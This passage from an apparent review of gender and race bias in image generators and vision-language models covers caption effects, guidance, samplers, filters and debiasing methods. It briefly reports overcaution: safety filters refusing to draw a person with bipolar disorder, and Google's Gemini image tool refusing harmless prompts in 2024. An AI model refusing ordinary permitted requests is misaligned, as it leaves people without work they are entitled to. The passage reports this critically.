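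Some people do wear traditional dress, and Alsudais had no figures on how many. But people who live in a country can judge whether a picture of it looks right. For *Back to the Communities* (2025), eight groups of evaluators assessed images of their own cultures. Participants from Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Uganda repeatedly said that the clothes came from their culture but were too heavily patterned, or didn't match what people of that age or region wear now. These comments come closer to showing exaggeration than a count of costumes does. Several groups also complained that the images mixed their country with others.

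The evaluators disagreed about whether such stereotypes do harm. Ugandan participants thought they could hurt tourism, whereas Swiss participants recognised the idealised image that Switzerland promotes to tourists.

One possible cause is that some countries appear less often in web data. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) found lower stereotype scores for nationalities with more internet users. But it compared only India, Mexico and Iran, and three countries would appear in that order by chance one time in six. The countries also differ in many ways besides internet use.

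### Comparing the pictures with the training images

Seshadri and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion against its own training data. They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures of each with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A photo of an engineer at work". For comparison, they took a random 500 training images per occupation whose captions mentioned it. Amplification for one occupation is

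A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. The formula compares how far each is from an even split. Women were 10% of the generated engineers and 25% of those in the training images, so amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4, across all occupations and prompts, was 12.57 points.

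The captions and prompts differ in ways that weaken this evidence of amplification. Almost 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, but none of the prompts did. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

This habit changes the mix of images whose captions resemble a prompt like "a mechanic". Suppose a collection has 20 images of female mechanics and 80 of male ones. At the rates above, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men have captions that don't state their gender. Women are then 20% of all the mechanics but only about 10% of those whose captions say just "mechanic". The engineers followed the same pattern, with women making up 40% of those whose captions stated gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. The generator's 10% matches the second figure, so by that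 comparison it didn't amplify the stereotype.

Captions and prompts differ in other ways. A caption with the word "president" may describe the head of a company or a basketball club, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" usually produces an image of a national leader. For each occupation, Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions worded most like the prompt. The table gives the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4 relative to each set of training images.

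| Training images used for comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |

Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts, which lowered amplification to 0.68 points. This result was partly inevitable, because some captions state the gender, as in "female mechanic", and the generator drew the stated gender 98% of the time. Amplification was 2.05 points for captions that don't state gender, which is the more useful figure. Even that comes from captions the model had trained on, so amplification might be higher for new captions in the same style.

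Mismatched captions therefore account for most, but perhaps not all, of the original 12.57 points. With both restrictions in place, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of", which was not. Wording can even change which gender appears more often. A "portrait photo" of an attorney usually showed a man, while an attorney "at work" usually showed a woman.

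The averages also exclude occupations where the majority switched from women in the training images to men in the generated ones, or the reverse. An occupation where women made up 55% of the training images and 20% of the generated ones would be excluded, although that shift is larger than the one for engineers. A generator that defaults to men could produce many such reversals, so the analysis may miss some of the biggest changes.

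### Does it count as amplification if the prompt is vague?

One answer is that the model reproduces, without amplifying, the mix of pictures it saw captioned "engineer" with no mention of gender. That mix is skewed because caption writers treated male engineers as normal and female ones as worth pointing out. On this view, the first row of the table compares two different things, because pictures whose captions leave out gender don't represent pictures of engineers in general.

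The other answer is based on what the user sees. Someone who types "a photo of an engineer" gets images in which 10% of the engineers are women, although women were 25% of the engineers in the training images. The user never sees the training captions and has no reason to care how the people who wrote them used the word "female". Short prompts are also an ordinary way to use these systems. Smith and colleagues give the drop from 25% to 10% as their example of amplification and don't mention the correction for captions.

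Training seems to add little to the associations between captions and pictures, but the finished system still shows users a less varied set of engineers than its training images contain. This distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the captions are the problem, changing only the training method would leave this source of bias in place. A developer could instead rewrite the captions to mention gender equally often for everyone or, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest, to resemble the prompts people actually use.

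This is also one of the few cases where combining images and text could itself explain the amplification. A generator trained on the same pictures of engineers without captions would draw women 25% of the time if it copied the pictures faithfully. The captions split those pictures into groups, and a prompt that omits gender leads the generator to the group with the fewest women. Nobody has trained such an image-only generator, so this remains a prediction.

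Later work has not settled which training images to compare with the generated ones. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines gender in Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers, but it reports only how the bias changes with the sampling settings, because training captions differ from prompts, which makes the bias in the training data hard to estimate.

Kolli and colleagues tested whether detailed prompts lead to less stereotyping than vague ones, using 92 occupations, four recent generators and 66,240 images. Some prompts named only the occupation, some added a fitting place and activity, and others added unrelated ones, such as a doctor exercising in a park. The gender balance hardly changed for many strongly gendered occupations. Across all three kinds of prompt, 98% to 100% of the dancers were women and 97% to 100% of the carpenters were men, depending on the generator. The researchers chose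 these examples to illustrate persistent stereotypes, so they don't show how common that persistence is.

The paper also reports that unrelated settings made visual features more concentrated. Its score is

concentration = 1 − H / log(number of labels)

where H is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The score is 0 when all labels are equally common and 1 when every image has the same one. With all occupations pooled, it rose from 0.452 for plain prompts to 0.499 for unrelated settings. But when Kolli and colleagues calculated it for each occupation and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

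When images of different occupations are pooled, the score can rise without any stereotype getting stronger. If every doctor is shown in a hospital and every chef in a kitchen, each occupation scores 1 for its setting, but the pooled score is lower because the images are split between two places. If they are all shown in a park instead, each occupation still scores 1, but the pooled score rises to 1 because the occupations now look more alike, even though a park is not a stereotypical setting for either.

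These results fit the explanation based on captions. A prompt can describe the park, the weather and the doctor's running shoes but still be vague about gender, so the generator has to rely on what it learned. However, Kolli and colleagues did not compare their images with any training data, so they can't tell whether the generators copied these associations or exaggerated them.

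## Which parts of a text-to-image system add bias?

A text-to-image system turns a prompt into a picture in several stages, each of which could change who appears in it. In some systems, a language model first rewrites the prompt. A text encoder then turns the words into embeddings, and a denoising network uses them to turn random noise into an image. A procedure called guidance strengthens the prompt's influence, a sampler sets the number and kind of denoising steps, and a safety filter may block the result. The denoising network could affect who appears even without any text, so image-only generators are a useful starting point.

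### Generators without text

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained image generators without captions or labels on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing images. They then used a classifier to label 10,000 generated images and a set of real ones, and compared how common each attribute was in the two sets.

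For clear-cut attributes, such as "male" and "eyeglasses", the share changed by an average of 0.71 percentage points on CelebA and 0.98 on DeepFashion. For attributes on a spectrum, such as "young" and "smiling", the average change was at least 3.25 points on CelebA and at least 4.73 on DeepFashion.

Much of that second result comes from the classifier. Suppose 10% of the real faces look just too old for it to call them "young". A generator that made every face look slightly younger would raise the share of young people by 10 points. Few faces are on the borderline between wearing glasses and not wearing them, so an equally small change would barely affect the share classified as wearing glasses. Zhang and colleagues sorted the attributes by how many images lie near the classifier's dividing line, which is why they count blond hair, but not brown hair, as clear-cut.

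If a generator without text keeps the share of men within about one percentage point of its training data, the larger shifts in text-to-image systems might come from the text or from how the system uses it. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it measured one attribute at a time and a stereotype is a link between two. A generator could keep the shares of men and of smiling people unchanged and still show fewer of the men smiling. The models were also trained on tidy, specialised datasets rather than images from the web. The choice of model mattered too, since even without text, a small diffusion model and BigGAN, an older type of generator, shifted more than the large diffusion model. A direct test would train the same network on the same images with and without captions, and leave guidance off both times.

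### Rewriting the prompt

If a language model expands "a botanist" into a paragraph about a man with a grey beard, the image generator will draw a man, and the bias will have come from the language model alone. Other systems skip the written description and pass the language model's embeddings directly to the image generator. In both designs, the developer can give the language model a system prompt, a standing instruction about how to interpret what users type.

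*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators that use a language model, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use older text encoders, including two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each generator made ten images for each of 1,024 prompts. Images from the generators with a language model were further from an equal mix of genders, ages, ethnicities and appearances, but they matched the prompts more closely. The two groups also differ in their training data and image networks, so the language model may not be the cause.

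A better test removed the system prompt and changed nothing else. Without it, the embeddings of neutral prompts such as "a botanist" had weaker associations with gender. When the researchers decoded the embeddings back into text, they often found gendered words that the user had never typed, but far fewer without the system prompt. Removing it also made the pictures for these short prompts more varied.

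The last step in Park and colleagues' argument is weaker. The decoded text and the finished image matched on demographic attributes 64% of the time, which they take as a sign that the bias passes from one to the other. But if 80% of the people in both the texts and the images were male, the two would match on gender 68% of the time by chance. Chance matches would be less frequent for attributes with more than two values, so the 64% figure means little without a chance baseline.

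Bias also rose as prompts became more detailed, and the most detailed prompts were occupations that a language model had expanded into descriptions. This rise, too, could occur even if the language model chose men and women equally often. All ten images for a prompt share one description, so one prompt could produce ten men and the next ten women. A score calculated separately for each prompt would count both sets as completely skewed.

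### The text encoder

Older versions of Stable Diffusion encode prompts with CLIP, which has gender associations of its own. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) measured how close CLIP places the name of an occupation to the male and female versions of that name. The table shows five of the paper's 12 occupations.

| Occupation | Similarity to "male" version | Similarity to "female" version |
|---|---|---|
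| Firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 |
| Doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 |
| Librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 |
| Hairdresser | 0.951 | 0.958 |
| Nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 |

Nine of the 12 jobs were closer to the male version, including librarian, a job mostly held by women in the United States. This looks like the male default that audits have found in generated pictures. Part of it could come from the wording, if adding "female" changes any phrase's embedding more than adding "male" does. Running the same test on phrases unrelated to work would show how much of the result comes from the wording.

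A skewed embedding biases the output only if the rest of the system responds to it. *FAIRT2V* (2026) found that the strength of an occupation's gender association in CLIP correlated with the gender shift in videos generated from neutral prompts. It calls the text pathway the primary source of bias in video generators, but a correlation across 16 occupations can't establish that. CLIP and the video network may have learned the same stereotypes from similar data.

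*LightFair* (2025) has stronger evidence because it changed the encoder. Stable Diffusion produced less biased images with a debiased text encoder. The paper also reports that the denoising network amplifies the bias it receives. That conclusion is based on comparing distances between text embeddings with distances between image embeddings, so it holds only if the two are on the same scale.

### When the prompt names the attribute

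Vague prompts are not the only source of bias, because a model can draw a stereotype even when the prompt contradicts it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *IMPLICIT-Bench* with 1,831 scenes, each described in a neutral, a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical version. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man in every sampled image when the prompt asked for "a woman mover".

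Overall, Qwen-Image followed 72.0% of the stereotypical requests and 48.1% of the anti-stereotypical ones. The researchers had selected scenes in which its neutral images leaned towards the stereotype, so these aren't rates for ordinary prompts. The gap was widest in scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype. There, it followed 97% of the stereotypical requests and 54% of the anti-stereotypical ones.

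Success with anti-stereotypical requests was about 53% whether the default was moderate or strong, so the detailed results don't quite support the conclusion that a strong default makes a model worse at following contrary requests. Success with stereotypical requests did rise, as expected when the model would have drawn the stereotype anyway. The failures also changed. With a strong default, 31.0% of the images for anti-stereotypical requests showed the stereotype instead, compared with 2.8% where there was no default.

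The system can fail to follow details the user gave, such as the word "woman", as well as fill in details the user left out. The experiment can't show whether the encoder gives the word too little weight or the image network fails to act on it.

### Guidance

Guidance is a more likely cause of amplification than the denoising network, because it is designed to move the output away from what the network learned. In their survey, Smith and colleagues attribute amplification to the network, arguing that exaggerating the data's skews helps it minimise its training error. This is doubtful, because in theory a network that minimised this error perfectly would reproduce the mix of images in its data, including the minority.

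Pictures made without guidance often fit the prompt poorly. Classifier-free guidance, the usual remedy, has the network predict the noise in the unfinished image twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. It then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = ε(prompt) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

Here ε is the predicted noise and w the guidance weight. With w = 0 there is no guidance. (Many papers use a scale on which 1 means no guidance, so w = 1 here is 2 on that scale.) Ideally, this is like drawing images with probabilities proportional to

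p(image | prompt) · [p(image | prompt) / p(image)]^w

The fraction in brackets is large for images that are more common with the prompt than without it.

Suppose men are 75% of the engineers in the training images and half of the people in all images. Men are then 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as common among engineers as among people in all images, and women are 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as common. With w = 1, men get a weight of 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 and women get 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Men make up 1.125/(1.125 + 0.125) = 90% of the generated engineers.

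The result depends on the mix of people in images made without a prompt. In the table, men are always 75% of the engineers, and only that mix changes.

| Men in images without a prompt | Men among engineers, w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| 80% | 75% | 69% | 63% |

In the second row, the share of men is lower among engineers than among people in general, so guidance lowers it further. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes images that match the prompt from the average image, whether or not that difference is a stereotype.

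In the first row, the share of women falls from 25% to 10%, the same drop that Seshadri and colleagues found for engineers in Stable Diffusion. The match is a coincidence, since the numbers here are invented, and Seshadri and colleagues traced most of the average amplification to captions. The formula is also too simple, because it treats all pictures of male engineers as equally typical, though guidance acts on clothes, tools and backgrounds as well as gender. Applying guidance step by step also doesn't produce exactly these final probabilities. At the default setting of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (w = 6.5), the toy case would give one woman for about every 3,800 men.

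Real generators are much less extreme but move in the predicted direction. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance settings. In FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points between settings. Most of the change happened at the low end of the guidance scale, so a user who adjusts an already high setting may notice little difference.

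They also used a separate classifier to steer an image-only generator trained on CelebA towards smiling or blond faces. Across the guidance settings, the share of women varied by 20.6 points for smiling faces and 39.2 points for blond ones. Zhang and colleagues' unguided generators, trained on the same dataset, shifted clear-cut attributes by less than a point on average. The two studies measured different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that guidance is more likely than the denoising network to add bias.

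Guidance may also help explain why generators exaggerate male majorities more than female ones. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, using four prompt wordings for each. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance raised men's share in 96.2% of cases for occupations where most US workers are men, but raised women's share in only 39.6% of cases for occupations where most are women. The two figures were much closer in Stable Diffusion 3, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

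The likely reason is that the images these models associate with an empty prompt lean female. Guidance then pushes an occupation further towards women only if it is already more than about 60% female, and pushes it towards men if it is below that. To test this, the researchers shifted the embedding of the empty prompt towards "male". The turning point moved from 63% women to 50% in FLUX.2 and from 61% to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3, and the asymmetry shrank in both.

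Guidance can't account for all of the skew, though. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested three prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Lawyers looked mostly male and librarians mostly female across a wide range of guidance settings, while scientists stayed close to an even split.

### The sampler

The sampler controls how many steps the system takes to turn noise into a picture, and whether it adds fresh noise along the way. Developers choose these settings for speed and image quality. *How I Met Your Bias*, by Nathan Roos and colleagues, showed that the settings also affect bias, even when the trained model stays the same.

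The clearest results come from small models with known training data. In one dataset, most images of a given handwritten digit share a background colour. In another, almost all the faces labelled young are women and almost all those labelled old are men. The same trained model can reduce or amplify these biases, depending on its settings. With weak guidance and few generation steps, the generated images followed the patterns less often than the training images did, but they followed them more often with strong guidance or many steps.

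The researchers suggest that taking few steps causes numerical errors early on, which push some images towards rarer combinations. Fresh noise increased the bias only in the middle of the process, which they think is when the biased feature takes shape. Most paths from noise to picture lead to the common combination, so an image pushed off its path will probably end up on one of those.

One experiment with Stable Diffusion 2.1 used the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of denoising steps from 6 to 250. The share of men tended to rise with the number of steps, from a low of 94.9% to a high of 98.7%. The share of women therefore fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. Image quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising, so the extra steps reduced variety with little benefit. Without a figure for the training data, this doesn't prove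 amplification. Images made in very few steps may also be rougher, which could make the automatic gender labels less reliable.

### The safety filter

A filter could skew the output even if everything before it were balanced. Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures of men and 100 of women, and the filter blocks 10 of the pictures of men and 50 of the pictures of women. Women would then appear in 36% of the pictures users receive. This is plausible if the filter relies on a model like CLIP, which associates images of women with words about sex.

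There is evidence that filters block many requests, but not that they change the mix of images in this way. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the neutral prompts that Dai and colleagues gave it, and most of those it refused were about race, religion and profession. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused almost none. Nano Banana 2 had the lower stereotype score, 3.16 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Since that score covers only the images it returned, some of its advantage may come from refusing the prompts most likely to produce a stereotype.

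Refusing a prompt can itself be harmful. Smith and colleagues call it "censorship bias" when filters suppress certain identities, and cite a system that refused to draw a person with bipolar disorder.

### Models that both read and draw

Unified models put image understanding and image generation into one system, usually around a language model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, tested six of them on 50 occupations, with 160 images for each. Their gender score is the difference between the shares of men and women, so 0 is an even split and 1 means that everyone has the same gender. Stable Diffusion scored 0.67, a split of about 84–16, and the unified models scored 0.83 to 0.90, or about 92–8 to 95–5. The race scores were closer, at 0.42 for Stable Diffusion and 0.42 to 0.48 for the unified models.

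The researchers then looked for the source of the bias in one model, VILA-U. Its language model writes an image as a series of tokens, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels. When most pictures for a neutral prompt showed men, the tokens resembled those for the same prompt with "male" added. The skew was therefore present before decoding, which points to the language model. The result doesn't show whether the stereotype came from text or from the images used to train VILA-U to generate pictures.

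Liu and colleagues also gave the models a blank image with written questions about the gender of people in various occupations. Janus often declined to name a gender, yet the images it generated were heavily skewed by gender. Its caution in answering questions evidently did not extend to generating images, just as chat models' caution with written questions often does not extend to pictures.

*Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with newer models. On a score that rewards an equal mix of genders, ages and skin tones, the seven unified models got 35 to 83, while three specialised image generators got 94, 238 and 273. The scale isn't linear, so a score of 273 doesn't mean that a generator is three times as fair as one with 94. LlamaGen, one of the specialised generators, also produces images token by token, so this method can't be what makes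 unified models less fair.

Zhao and colleagues found that bias grew in BLIP3-o in the layer that connects the language model to the image decoder, and in Harmon during the first ten steps of image generation. The location in VILA-U was different from both, so unified models don't seem to share a single faulty part.

These systems may share a lack of variety. BLIP3-o's language model sent the decoder almost the same signal each time. If a system draws nearly the same picture on every attempt, a modest majority in its training data can become almost everyone in its output, just as a captioner that always picks the most likely word turns 60% "man" into 100%. Researchers could check this by measuring how much backgrounds, poses and clothes vary too. If those are also unusually uniform, the gender skew is partly a result of this general lack of variety.

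## Can the bias be reduced, and is it enough to correct one modality?

Developers can correct the text side of a multimodal system, the image side or both. Few researchers have compared all three options on the same model, which would show whether correcting one side is enough. For CLIP, correcting one side can remove much of the skew, but which side works better depends on the version of the model. Correcting both has sometimes worked less well than correcting only the side that works better.

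### Correcting one side of CLIP

In theory, correcting either the text or the images should be enough. To score an image against a phrase, CLIP multiplies their embeddings number by number and adds up the products. Suppose one of these numbers tracks gender, and is 0.2 for "a photo of a CEO", 0.5 for pictures of men and −0.5 for pictures of women. It then adds 0.10 to the score of every picture of a man and subtracts 0.10 from the score of every picture of a woman. Setting the number to zero in either the phrase or the pictures removes this gap. If each correction only halves the number, correcting both leaves a quarter of the gap, so a second correction should help or at least do no harm.

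An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, ran this test on two versions of CLIP. They attached a sparse autoencoder to the text encoder, the image encoder or both. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for entries that were active for at least 90% of the examples of one gender but not for the other, set the strongest ones to zero and turned the list back into an embedding.

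They then searched about 11,000 photographs of faces with prompts that mentioned no gender. Their measure, Max Skew, is the logarithm of the ratio between the more common gender's share of the results and its fair share. The table multiplies Max Skew by 100, so a score of 33.5 corresponds to a split of about 70–30, and 16.2 to about 59–41.

| Side corrected | ViT-B/16, occupations | ViT-B/16, stereotypes | ViT-L/14, occupations | ViT-L/14, stereotypes |
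|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.5 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 30.0 |
| Text | 16.2 | 8.1 | 27.6 | 21.2 |
| Image | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.4 | 11.2 |
| Both | 19.4 | 10.3 | 25.1 | 24.2 |

Correcting only the text worked best in the smaller model, and correcting only the images worked best in the larger one. Correcting both was never best, with this set of prompts or the other two. The simple arithmetic can't explain that, so the corrections must change more than gender. An and colleagues warn that the rebuilt embeddings may drift towards the autoencoder's training data. If the text and image embeddings drift in different directions, they may no longer match well.

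Kavuri and colleagues retrained each side of CLIP and PaliGemma2 separately, and also retrained both sides together. With the full set of counter-stereotypical examples, retraining both sides of CLIP left a gender gap of 7 points, compared with 8 for the image side alone. In PaliGemma2, it left a gap of 10 points, compared with 7 for the text side alone. Retraining both sides on the full set gave the highest accuracy in both models. With only a selected third of the data, retraining both sides left a larger gap than retraining the better side alone, by 5 points in CLIP and 16 in PaliGemma2.

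The debiasing method matters as much as which modality it corrects. In An and colleagues' comparison, an older text-only method, which projects gender out of the text embeddings, raised the skew for occupations from 33.7 to 37.4. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) used a language model to write a balanced set of sentences and tuned CLIP's prompts on them. It reports results comparable to those of methods that train on images.

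### Why the two sides need different corrections

*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* ran embedding association tests on each of CLIP's encoders. The image encoder associated men with careers and women with family. The text encoder's clearest biases involved race and the link between gender and science. By the paper's scoring, it placed men closer to the liberal arts and women closer to science, the reverse of the usual stereotype. The image encoder showed a weak association in the stereotypical direction, but it was not statistically significant.

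This mismatch is a problem for CLIP-clip, a method from *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021). CLIP-clip finds the positions in the image embeddings that reveal the most about gender and deletes them from both the image and the text embeddings. This lowered gender bias among the top ten search results by 18% to 24%, depending on the photographs. But the text encoder may store gender in different positions from the image encoder. Deleting a position from both embeddings also removes the same product from the score as setting it to zero in the image embedding alone, so CLIP-clip is closer to a correction of one modality than it seems.

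The joint method leaves CLIP itself unchanged and trains a small extra module:

1. The module receives a picture, a matching text such as "a photo of a female dancer", and the same text with "male" instead.
2. For each embedding, it estimates the part that carries the bias. Subtracting this part gives the corrected embedding.
3. One training penalty makes the biased parts of the picture and the text resemble each other. It does this indirectly, by comparing how similar each part is to a long list of recent examples.
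4. Another penalty makes the "male" and "female" texts interchangeable after correction, while keeping their original similarities to pictures. The pictures have no swapped versions, so the penalty only preserves their similarities to texts.

The table shows gender results for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, with Max Skew converted into how far the most overrepresented group exceeds its expected share. The module was trained on FairFace, while FACET contains full-body photographs.

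| Method | Side corrected | Excess, FairFace | Excess, FACET | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Neither | 24% | 61% | 68.3% |
| Biased-prompts | Text | 17% | 58% | 65.1% |
| CLIP-clip | Both, same positions | 11% | 61% | 68.0% |
| Joint method | Both, aligned | 8% | 56% | 68.1% |

The joint method reduced accuracy in recognising objects only slightly, though the share of captions for which CLIP found the right picture among its top five fell from 85.5% to 84.3%. Its main weakness, shown in the FACET column, is that a correction learned from cropped faces removed most of the skew among similar faces but hardly any in photographs that also showed bodies, clothes and surroundings.

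The rows differ in method as well as in which side they correct, so they don't show that correcting both sides caused the improvement. Comparing the joint method with and without step 3, the alignment step, is more informative. For race, the skew score fell from 0.528 to 0.353 with the step and only to 0.492 without it. For gender, the step made little difference, and on FACET the results were slightly better without it. In the largest CLIP model, after training on another set of faces, CLIP-clip reduced gender skew more than the joint method did on all three sets of photographs.

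### One correction for many tasks

Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, designed a correction that works on text or images and on encoders or decoders. They train a classifier to predict gender from an embedding and find the 50 numbers in the embedding that it relies on most. They replace these with average values from examples whose gender the classifier could not predict with confidence. Deleting the numbers would not work for a captioner or an image generator, because the next component requires an embedding of fixed length.

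| Task and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image search, CLIP | Skew towards one gender | 0.172 | 0.074 |
| Classification, CLIP | Gap between genders (points) | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| Captioning, BLIP | Combined gender error | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Image generation, SDXL | Wrong gender when the prompt names one | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Image generation, SDXL | Leading gender's share, neutral prompts | 83.3% | 81.6% |

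The improvement in captioning is smaller than the margin of error. The score in the last row, which measures stereotypes in pictures of people such as engineers, barely changed. Jung and colleagues generated only ten pictures for each profession, so a generator that chose either gender with equal probability would still score about 62%. The correction therefore removed only about 8% of the skew above that level.

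One of the older methods in their comparison, which shifts embeddings until a classifier can no longer detect gender, failed badly with SDXL. It produced almost exclusively one gender, even when the prompt asked for the other. Hiding gender in an embedding can work for a search engine, which selects from real pictures, but a generator still has to produce a picture of someone.

### Repairing captions

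A separate model can also correct a captioner's mistakes after the caption is written. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, trained one, called LIBRA, on human captions from COCO that they had deliberately made more stereotyped. For example, if a caption described a woman in a tie, and a classifier given the caption without its gender word predicted "man", they changed "woman" to "man". They also removed 15% of the words in a caption, had a language model fill the gaps, and kept the new version if it made the person's gender easier to guess. LIBRA learned to restore the original caption from the image and the altered caption.

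They then applied LIBRA to the output of nine captioners. The leakage score, LIC, fell for all nine, including from 4.7 to 1.5 for UpDn and from 2.4 to 0.3 for Oscar. These scores are much lower than those from their 2022 study, so they are comparable only with each other. Gender errors fell for seven captioners, with the largest drop, from 23.6% to 5.7%, for the weakest. They rose for the two that had made the fewest errors, from 3.0% to 4.6% for Oscar and from 3.5% to 4.1% for GRIT. Equalizer, in contrast, had reduced errors but increased leakage.

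The extra errors in Oscar's captions often came from pictures that didn't show the person clearly. For one picture of a distant skateboarder, Oscar wrote "man" and LIBRA changed it to "girl". Oscar's word matched the label, but it may have been chosen only because most skateboarders in COCO are men. "Person" would have been a better word than either.

A control experiment suggests that some of the benefit had little to do with gender. Hirota and colleagues trained another repair model on captions with random changes. It lowered UpDn's leakage from 4.7 to 2.2, most of the way to LIBRA's 1.5, but lowered Oscar's only from 2.4 to 2.0.

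Standard quality scores can also fall when a caption becomes fairer. COCO's annotators tended to write that women were "posing" and men "standing". When LIBRA described a man in front of an ice cream truck as "posing", a score based on shared wording fell from 79.6 to 47.5, although the caption still fitted the picture. A score based on how well the caption matched the image rose slightly.

LIBRA needs the image as well as the text, because the words "a man on a surfboard" are enough to recognize a stereotype but not to tell whether the surfer is a woman.

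### Chat models

Recent corrections for chat models mostly act on the image. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) find the direction in the model's image representations that separates women from men. When the model receives a photograph of a man, they shift its representation towards "woman" and run the language model on both versions. At each word, they find the layer where the two versions disagree most and combine the two predictions from that layer, giving more weight to the more confident one. They report reductions of 61% in gender bias about occupations, 48% in racial stereotypes, and 38% in the difference in stereotyped words between descriptions of men and women.

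Combining the two versions could also weaken correct information. If a user asks whether the person in a photograph is a man, the shifted version is wrong. Xiao and colleagues report that the model's general abilities barely declined, but general tests may contain few such questions.

An and colleagues also applied their autoencoder to the chat model InternVL2. They asked the model questions about jobs, skills and personal qualities, and counted how often the rate of "yes" answers differed significantly between pictures of men and pictures of women. The autoencoder reduced the number of significant differences by 40% to 50%.

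Both teams measured bias in responses to pictures, so their main results don't show how the models respond when the same question is asked in text alone. Xiao and colleagues' method can't reduce bias in those responses, because without a picture it has nothing to shift. This matters less if the model already abstains on written questions, as many do, but a model that stereotypes in both modalities would need a second correction. Researchers could check whether a model needs one by asking each question in both forms, before and after the first correction. They should include questions with a known answer, as Chen and colleagues did in MultiBBQ.

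### Image generators

A developer can try to reduce bias in an image generator by rewriting the prompt, retraining the model or intervening during image generation. Rewriting the prompt takes the least effort and corrects only the text. When a user asks for "a doctor", the system adds a randomly chosen description such as "female" or "Latino" before generating the image. Smith and colleagues note that this works even on models whose internals are secret, but call it a superficial patch because the model's associations stay the same.

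A stronger practical objection to correcting only the text is that the added word may not change the picture. In scenes that Dai and colleagues chose because the default pictures were stereotyped, Qwen-Image followed only about half of the requests that contradicted a stereotype. At that rate, adding "woman" to half of the prompts for a mover would put women in only about a quarter of the pictures.

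Retraining can address those associations directly. Retraining a large generator from scratch is usually too expensive, so some researchers add a small number of weights and train only those, penalizing the model when the mix of people in its pictures departs from a chosen target. Others edit only the layers that connect words to the image. These changes last and don't slow down generation, but they require access to the model and a target chosen in advance.

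Methods that intervene during generation check the unfinished images. If too many are starting to show men, the system steers the next steps towards women. The developer can change the target without retraining the model, but the extra calculations at every step slow generation. Smith and colleagues found no standard test that compares all these methods on bias, image quality, faithfulness to the prompt, new subjects and side effects, so it is too early to say which works best.

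### Gemini in February 2024

A correction for bias can go wrong, as it did in Google's Gemini app. In early February 2024, Google added a feature for creating images of people, built on its image model Imagen 2. Users soon complained that its pictures misrepresented the race of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

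Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. It also wanted requests for, say, football players or someone walking a dog to produce people of more than one ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and promised extensive testing before restoring the feature.

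Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant rewriting prompts, retraining the model or both, so the episode isn't clear evidence against any one technique. It does show the danger of applying one demographic mix to every request. Raghavan proposed showing a range of people when the prompt doesn't specify what kind of person to show, and following the prompt when it names a type of person or a historical or cultural setting. This would address the complaint about historical accuracy only if the system recognised the setting, which is easy for "a Viking king" and harder for "a surgeon in an old photograph".

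### What should the target be?

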